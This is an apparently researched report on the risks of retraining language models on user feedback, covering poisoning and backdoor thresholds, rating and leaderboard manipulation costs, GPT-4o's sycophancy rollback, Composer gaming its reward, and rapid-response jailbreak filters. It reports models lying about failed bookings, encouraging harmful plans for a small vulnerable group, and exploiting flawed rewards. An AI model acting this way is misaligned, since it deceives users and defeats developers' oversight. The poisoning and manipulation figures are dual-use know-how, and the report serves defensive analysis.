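*n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task, and *c* represents how hard it is to attach it to the trigger. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, which are illustrative values, then *L* is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 63% with 5,000 of them and 76% with 100,000, while adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

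The experiments fit this fairly well. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, and also when the researchers removed the names. Poisoning still required a minimum of about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B alongside 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

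The experiments used small models and didn't train on user ratings. In the experiment closest to a safety problem, the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose only from 6.7% to 15.7%. However, a large collection of ratings would often contain the right kind of clean data, because honest users ask similar questions without the trigger. A developer checking a suspicious batch needs to train the trial model on the full mixture, because a trial on that batch alone could easily reveal nothing wrong.

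By contrast, Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who couldn't create a general backdoor through preference data when less than about 5% of it was poisoned. A poisoning rate of 1% could therefore fail in one attack, succeed in another, and work better than a rate of 100% in a third.

### Poison in several stages, and poison that waits

Rando and Tramèr poisoned a single stage of post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who could reach two stages. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, the preference data or both, so that a trigger phrase made models comply with harmful requests.

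In one set of experiments, the preference data trained a reward model, which then scored the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect by the end, because training on clean preference data suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning 5% of the preference data while leaving the fine-tuning data clean also had almost no effect. Poisoning both largely succeeded in models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but not in a model with 1.7 billion.

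DPO was easier to attack. Poisoning up to 4% of the relevant fine-tuning examples alone had no effect, but when 1.5% of the preference pairs alone were poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests. When 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the preference pairs were both poisoned, it succeeded on all of them. These percentages can't be compared exactly because they refer to different datasets. The fine-tuning percentages are shares of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is only about 22 examples.

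These combined attacks used the same trigger at both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later one dominated when both were present. An ordinary user's ratings normally reach only the preference stage, so an outsider would also need a way into the fine-tuning data. A developer could accidentally provide one by reusing highly rated conversations as fine-tuning examples.

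A clean training stage between two poisoned ones offers some protection. In a three-stage pipeline, clean DPO in the middle stage largely suppressed a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning, and poisoned data in the final stage did not restore it. But a backdoor introduced during DPO survived into the final stage.

A harmless correction can also trigger bad behavior that an attacker planted in the model earlier. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared models that behaved well until someone fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The models then inserted advertising, refused harmless requests or became easy to jailbreak. The attacker has to control the model before its release, so the attack mainly threatens companies that adapt other people's models. It is much less of a threat to a chatbot whose developer trained it from scratch.

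*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to models that take actions such as sending emails. In one of these models, harmless fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful actions from 14% to 93.9%. A developer who tested such a model only before correcting it would miss this increase.

Lee and colleagues' defence first records how the model responds to 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning. At each training step, it estimates the effect of the next change and penalises the change if it would make those responses less likely or make the model treat similar harmless requests in the same way. Across four models, this kept the average rate of harmful actions at or below 14.2%. Mixing the recorded responses into the training data also suppressed the poison in a text model, but that model refused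 44% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 2% with Lee and colleagues' defence.

### Limits per account and agreement among raters

The rating experiments didn't include a limit on each account. The best evidence on such limits comes from sites that rank AI models by users' votes and from Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate notes that correct misleading posts.

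*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a cost model for an attacker who needs *N* votes when each account can cast at most *m*. Leaving out a one-off set-up cost, the attacker pays:

cost = (*N*/*m*, rounded up) × price of an account + *N* × price of a vote

Without a limit on ratings per account, an attacker needs only one account. With a limit of 10, an attacker who needs 200 ratings must have 20 accounts, which isn't much of an obstacle given the black market that Bursztein described. If the number of ratings needed is nearly constant, the attack doesn't cost more as the product grows.

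Random sampling makes the attack much more expensive. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies coordinated manipulation of Community Notes, finds that maintaining accounts is the main cost and calculates that sampling 1% of raters would force an attacker to have 100 times as many. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that collects more ratings than it needs. If the developer draws *S* ratings at random from a pool of *P*, an attacker who needs *k* of them in the training set must submit about:

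*k* × *P*/*S*

If an attacker needs 200 of their ratings in a sample of 10,000 drawn from a million, they have to submit 20,000 ratings, which takes 2,000 accounts at 10 ratings each. If the developer keeps the sample size *S* fixed, the attack gets harder as the product grows. A small product, though, has too few ratings to discard 99% of them. These figures are calculations and still need to be tested on a language model.

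Another defence is to use a rating only when independent people agree with it. Community Notes looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree, but *Gaming Consensus* describes a way for coordinated accounts to manipulate its scores. The attack works only if those accounts can rate the notes they want to influence. An operator can recalculate each note's score using only ratings that the operator requested, and hold the note back if the score changes too much.

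Suppose a chatbot can learn from an answer only after three randomly chosen users approve it. An attacker who controls 1% of the accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of controlling all three. But honest users make mistakes too, and many would approve working code without noticing that it skips a security check. The developer would also have to wait for their replies and show them other people's conversations, which raises a privacy problem.

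Discarding unusual votes is easier but has worked less well in tests. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter that removed votes that conflicted with the models' past results. The strongest attacks could still raise a model by more than six places in the rankings. Such a filter can also remove honest votes when a model has changed.

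A ranking based on more votes is somewhat harder to manipulate, because false votes have to outweigh honest ones. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) predicts that manipulation is feasible on LMArena's boards with about 100,000 votes and would take more false votes on the main board, which has over 5 million. It finds "no exponential advantage" from size.

### Trusted tests and tracing

General benchmarks missed the poison in both *LLM Hypnosis* and the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but a test aimed at the poisoned behaviour can be very sensitive. If a model writes insecure code 60% of the time, the chance that it writes none in answer to ten independent coding questions is 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000. Developers can hold such tests out of the training data and run them on every candidate version, but they can't write one for every possible false fact or backdoor trigger.

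An influence function traces a model's behaviour to its training data by estimating how much each example changes the model's results on a chosen set of trusted cases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this method on a public collection of human preferences, after flipping some of them to imitate raters who favour long or flattering answers. The method detected the altered preferences better than every alternative in the comparison. But the trusted cases must be free of the bias and designed to expose it, so the developer still needs some idea of what to look for.

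The training method can also be made more tolerant of flipped preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO designed for a fixed budget of flips, similar to the corruption budgets for simpler learning systems. It also reports a lack of earlier defences against deliberate attacks on this kind of training.

Simple records of where each rating came from would help even without these methods. A developer who discovers a group of false accounts could find every model version trained on their ratings, then roll back or retrain without those ratings. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records in auditable form and consider data auditing significantly underdeveloped. Developers should probably keep the records out of the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, removing or standardising anything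 in the training data that identifies its source, because a tag or template that appears only in poisoned examples could become the trigger.

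## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: honest ratings and a three-day failure

User ratings can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI blamed this partly on ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users, and its account doesn't mention any manipulation. The update had a wide reach, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

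### How the update passed its gates

The update included fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

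OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams who examined the update found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

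Before release, the new version went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline tests** put fixed sets of questions to the model, covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.
- **Safety tests** mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to block a launch.
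- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new version, which staff called HH, was the standout among several candidates. People preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that it felt slightly off.

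The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Delaying the launch for more A/B testing would probably not have helped, since users would have kept approving of the update. Some testers noticed a problem before the launch, but OpenAI had no rule that let them block it on their judgement when the test results looked good.

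### Detection and repair

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users |

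OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the rollout began, or two days after it finished. It made a partial repair within hours, and the full repair took about two more days. On the Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still restoring the old version for paying users (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*, 2025).

Users had complained almost immediately. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI therefore spent part of the detection time working out whether the complaints reflected a general problem. The A/B test lacked some of the information in these written complaints, because a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer and not, for example, that the answer was absurdly flattering.

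Training had put the sycophancy into the model's weights, and OpenAI quickly reduced it by editing the system prompt, a separate channel that doesn't depend on user ratings. The edit was only a partial fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts have less effect on a model's answers than further training. The edit reduced the harm while OpenAI carried out the rollback, which took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

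The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The worst of the failure was over in days, but a milder form had begun earlier and continued afterwards. A rollback can only restore an existing version, and OpenAI didn't have a recent one without the fault.

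### Why honest ratings reward agreement

People may honestly rate a harmful answer highly because they enjoy having their views confirmed, because the harm comes later, or because they can't tell that the answer is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training can turn a slight preference for such answers into a strong habit.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct them. Training favours answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a simple case, every answer that agrees scores *g* points more than every answer that corrects the user. The ideal result of training is then:

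odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*βg*)

Here *β* measures how strongly training pushes the model toward higher scores. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, a standard method of turning comparisons into scores gives a *g* of about 0.4. With that same rater preference, a model that originally agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time with *β* = 1 and 65% with *β* = 5.

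The formula also shows how adding a reward signal can weaken the effect of an existing one that hasn't changed. Suppose agreeing with a false belief earns 1 point less than correcting it under the primary signal but 2 points more under user ratings, and training uses a weighted average of the two. The next table uses these invented numbers, with *β* = 5 and a model that originally agrees 20% of the time.

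| Weight on user ratings | Advantage of agreeing (*g*) | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | 0.2% |
| 20% | −0.4 | 3% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 13% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 40% |
| 50% | +0.5 | 75% |

When the weight on ratings passes one third, training starts to increase sycophancy instead of reducing it. Several small changes that each looked harmless could together push a model past such a point, which would fit OpenAI's account.

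Real training only approximates this ideal. The effect is also small if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, since training then has little to amplify. But Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Gates that share the flaw of the signal they check

Meta ran similar training on real users' feedback and published more of the numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. About one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it to train two versions of a chat model. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in the other, alongside weights of 0.7 for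 helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A third version, the baseline, had no reward for hearts.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The paper's scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight, although Han and colleagues write in the introduction that the training maintained both. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly". They also warn that too much of this training can teach a model to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect hearts.

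Han and colleagues propose using the same reward model as a gate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once real users tried each version. This is strong evidence that the gate can predict hearts, but it doesn't show whether the answers are good. The version with 28% more hearts would have passed easily. They recommend combining the gate with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly measure positive tone.

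OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness. The company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether to launch it. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test, and the test result can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

If a test passes bad updates more often than good ones, an update that passes is more likely to be bad than one that hasn't been tested. Suppose, using invented rates, that one update in ten is too flattering, and that the A/B test passes 90% of flattering updates but only 60% of good ones. An update that passes then has a 14% chance of being too flattering, up from 10%. Now add a separate sycophancy test that stops 80% of flattering updates and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, only about 4% of the updates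 that pass both are too flattering.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024; ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, the main method in *LLM Hypnosis*, then started another round with the updated model.

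In one experiment, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, although it had been safety-trained and had behaved well at first.

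Williams and colleagues recognised that most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for this, so they repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the main version, the background implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description. The behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, although no attacker planted it.

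An A/B test would probably favour this model, since both groups get answers they like. Expert testers could easily miss the problem unless they posed as vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, as the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same.

The obvious defences had limited success. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even at up to 75% of the training data, and it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer overconfident. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of their trips. The researchers recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation it trained on, and designing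 tests for this problem.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers, but not how many real users belong to such a group. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people.

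### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned an extra test phase with volunteers for some releases.

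The best evidence of change comes from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052 (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

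These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself. If it scored answers the same way in training and in testing, this gate could share a flaw with its signal too, because the model might learn the kinds of flattery that the scoring misses. Some outside evidence also suggests improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

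It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now makes launch decisions differently. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company "changed how we use feedback" but gives no details. It also says OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

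A brief from Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company's later mental health figures because they covered a single point in time, used measures the company had chosen itself, and came with no commitment to regular updates. The brief proposed that AI companies publish how they approve each release and document who authorised it. Such records would show whether a tester's objection had ever stopped a launch.

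## Cursor's Composer: a new model version every five hours

OpenAI took about three days to detect the bad update to ChatGPT. In that time Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, could have released about 14 new versions of its model Composer. Composer is a coding agent that carries out requests by reading and editing files in the user's project and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained it on live users as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, dates the account to March 2026.

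### The five-hour cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. This yields billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals.
3. Training uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor looks for any significant loss of ability.
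5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Users can give feedback without pressing a rating button. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, feedback can include whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor keeps its full training method secret. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the model's reward signal in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

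The new versions went to users of Auto, a setting for people who don't want to choose a model. *Why does Cursor still have an 'Auto' model?*, a thread on the company's forum, suggests Auto for new users overwhelmed by the options. People new to coding are less likely to notice bad code, so a faulty version might take longer to detect.

Live feedback supplements a much larger amount of training on simulated coding sessions, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. A simulation can imitate a user's computer fairly well, but imitating the user is much harder. Cassano also said that models sometimes detect a simulation and behave differently in it. Live training can't replace simulation, though, because people would stop using a bad model and Cursor would get no feedback.

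### Why on-policy training favours speed

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average:

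0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of feedback, but each update makes the existing feedback out of date. To see why, take the formula that tells training which way to move the weights:

∇*J* = average of *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)

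Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action and *R* is the reward for that action. *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to increase the quantity after it. The formula is correct only if the average is taken over actions chosen by the current version of the model. Training on such data is called on-policy, and training on data from an older version is called off-policy.

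Suppose the old version made edit A 90% of the time and edit B 10% of the time, while the current version makes each 50% of the time. A developer can correct for the difference by counting each old example of A as 0.56 examples and each old example of B as 5. But the result depends heavily on a few examples of B, and by a standard measure 1,000 old examples are worth about 360 new ones. The problem is worse for an agent that makes hundreds of choices in a session, because the correction factors multiply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add that off-policy training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

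To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer took longer, even though users typically responded within an hour of an edit.

Training can still be on-policy with a hold if the model doesn't change in the meantime. If Cursor reviewed each batch of Composer data for 24 hours and kept serving the same version, the data would remain on-policy, but each cycle would take 29 hours, so the model would get about 0.8 updates a day instead of 4.8. Cassano said the chips used for training already spent long periods idle because of the on-policy requirement, and a hold would make this worse.

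Cassano said Cursor was shortening the interval between model versions to keep training stable while it found the right settings, but would later have to lengthen it. When an agent works alone for hours, the user can't judge the result until it finishes.

### What the fast loop gained

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among Auto users. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the margins of error or the number of updates behind these gains.

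The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all the benefit came from showing users fewer unwanted suggestions.

These improvements are useful, but delaying them by a day would do little harm. In the model for hold times, this means the harm from waiting (*h*) is low, much lower than for a fix to a dangerous fault. The loss from a malicious update (*L*) could be large, because people run the code that Composer writes. A longer hold would therefore probably be justified, if Cursor used the time to examine the data.

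The two gains in user response have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test. If Cursor rewarded the model for kept edits and penalized it for dissatisfied messages, as Daily Dose of Data Science suggests, the test measured much the same things that training rewarded. A kept edit isn't necessarily a good one, since a developer may keep insecure code for years because it appears to work.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

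A model games its reward when it learns to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor found two cases in live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never earned a negative reward. Because training penalized only ordinary failures, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

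In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, just as Tab is right to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. But because of a flaw in Composer's reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

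Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward gaming more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they say, cheating just earns the model a higher score, but in live use it annoys real users, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report. This depends on the reward capturing what users want, which OpenAI's thumbs-up signal failed to do. In the only case where they explain how the cheating was detected, they credit monitoring rather than user complaints.

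Gaming also happens in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a later model, asked during training to rebuild deleted features of a program, found leftover files that revealed parts of the answer. Cursor caught this with AI monitoring agents. The company can correct the reward in a simulation before anyone uses the model, but in the live loop users have already received the faulty version.

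### Whether many accounts could steer the model

Live feedback is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. A single user has little influence over a batch of billions of tokens, which gives Cursor some protection against a lone attacker who wants to change the model's general behaviour.

The protection is much weaker for a narrow target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch already contains 500,000 sessions, 40 of which involve a little-known software package. An attacker who adds one session involving that package from each of 60 accounts supplies 0.012% of the batch but 60% of the feedback about the package. A limit on each account's contribution wouldn't stop this, since every account contributes only once. The experiments on malicious ratings also suggest that diluting bad feedback in a large batch is a poor defence against such an attack. But nobody has published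 a test on a loop like Cursor's, and its very different reward could make an attack easier or harder.

Faster updates also give an attacker more opportunities. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 batches a week, so an account limited to 10 sessions per batch could still contribute about 336 sessions a week. The attacker can see how each new version behaves and adjust. By the time Cursor detects a problem, it may have released many more versions, each trained on data from the one before, so rolling back only the latest would accomplish little.

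On-policy training has one advantage against poisoning. If honest users reject the planted behaviour, their responses enter the next batch and training starts to reverse the damage within hours. The fast loop therefore corrects errors that users can see, such as code that crashes. It does much less to correct an insecure setting in code that runs normally, or a backdoor whose trigger honest users never type.

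### What the tests can catch

CursorBench is a demanding test of ability. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Cursor also tests whether the model handles vague requests, follows instructions, avoids unwanted edits, writes clean code and copes with interruptions. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't describe any test for backdoors or other planted behaviour. A model that writes insecure code for one obscure package could pass all these tests.

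Frequent releases create another problem if Cursor compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the score falls by 0.2 points per version, too little to distinguish from chance. After a week of five-hour cycles, the score would have fallen almost 7 points, although every version passed its comparison. Comparing each candidate with a fixed version from a week or a month earlier would reveal the decline.

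The tests can also leak into the training data. The technical report says that CursorBench avoids this problem completely because its tasks come from private sessions. Four months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of the company's code. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor left the benchmark out of the published results. The leak shows that a private test still needs to be protected from leaking into training data, though it affected a different model and doesn't show that the Composer loop passed any bad versions.

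Cursor's accounts of the Composer and Tab loops contain nothing about malicious feedback, fake accounts or limits on one user's influence. The same is true of the main text of the technical report, the announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, and Cassano's interview. Cursor may have defences that it keeps private, as it does its reward signal, but outsiders cannot judge them.

Cursor could preserve most of the speed by running the fast loop among a limited group of users and releasing a version to everyone else only after a day or more of checks. The data would stay on-policy because the group would always use the version in training. But the batches would be smaller, and an attacker who joined the group would make up a larger share of it.

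### Changes since March 2026

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), on 8 July Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 2 and for Composer 1.5, the model behind the published gains. Composer 2.5 remained available. Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. Cursor was still learning from its users on a large scale, but its announcement of Grok 4.5 doesn't mention live retraining.

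On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. By early November, the menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok among its models but no longer listed Composer. Later that month, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* described a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours, but again did not mention the live loop. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

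Few other companies seem to have worked this way when Cursor described the Tab loop. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models every few months. The practice could spread, since Cassano recommended that any company with enough AI usage train on its own product. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, said in the same interview that his company helps many customers with reinforcement learning. He didn't name another customer that retrains on live users every few hours.

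## Safety filters retrained on newly found jailbreaks

Delaying an update by a day does little harm for a coding model but can be much more harmful for a safety filter, because anyone who sees a working jailbreak can copy it until the developer corrects the filter.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for jailbreaks that succeed and then quickly block others of the same kind. Developers had been trying to build safeguards that resist every attack, but people had publicly broken even leading ones within hours of release.

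### How rapid response works

The method assumes that the developer can recognise a jailbreak after it has worked, for instance by running a slower check on the chatbot's answers. Another language model then writes variants that keep the jailbreak's style but ask for different harmful things. The developer retrains the filter on these variants and on harmless requests, so that it learns to recognise a type of attack instead of a single prompt.

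Peng and colleagues tested this on six types of jailbreak, with 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each type. After the filter had learned from one example of each type, the success rate of new attacks of those types fell more than 240-fold. The researchers also altered the attacks to imitate people adapting to the new filter, and the success rate of these unfamiliar versions fell more than 15-fold.

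The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced successful attacks by about 40%, but results didn't improve steadily across the models in between.

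Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier filter. Anthropic trained a filter on variants of the earlier half of the prompts, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than one with six chosen types of attack, although many of the later prompts may have resembled the earlier ones.

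Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying a filter could take days. Anthropic expected to make most such adjustments in 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposed a more basic weakness could require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks or months.

### The case for speed

Finding a good jailbreak can be much harder than copying one. Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier filter and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. If one of them had published the method, other people could have skipped most of that work.

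Anthropic was most concerned about public jailbreaks that work on most questions in a dangerous subject. It expected that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so fixing each jailbreak within days would repeatedly interrupt the project. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days.

Repair time greatly affects how much of the time attackers have a working jailbreak. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 20 days. If each repair takes two days, attackers have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If each takes ten days, they have one 50% of the time.

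Rapid response is much less useful when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the repair comes too late. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and Anthropic says its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help.

### False alarms without an attacker

Retraining on jailbreaks can make a filter block too many harmless requests, even when every report is genuine. In Anthropic's test, the share of advanced biology questions that the filter wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data could probably reduce these errors.

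Ordinary requests cause far fewer false alarms than advanced biology questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter had a 0.38% refusal rate on live traffic, and describes even this as a practical drawback.

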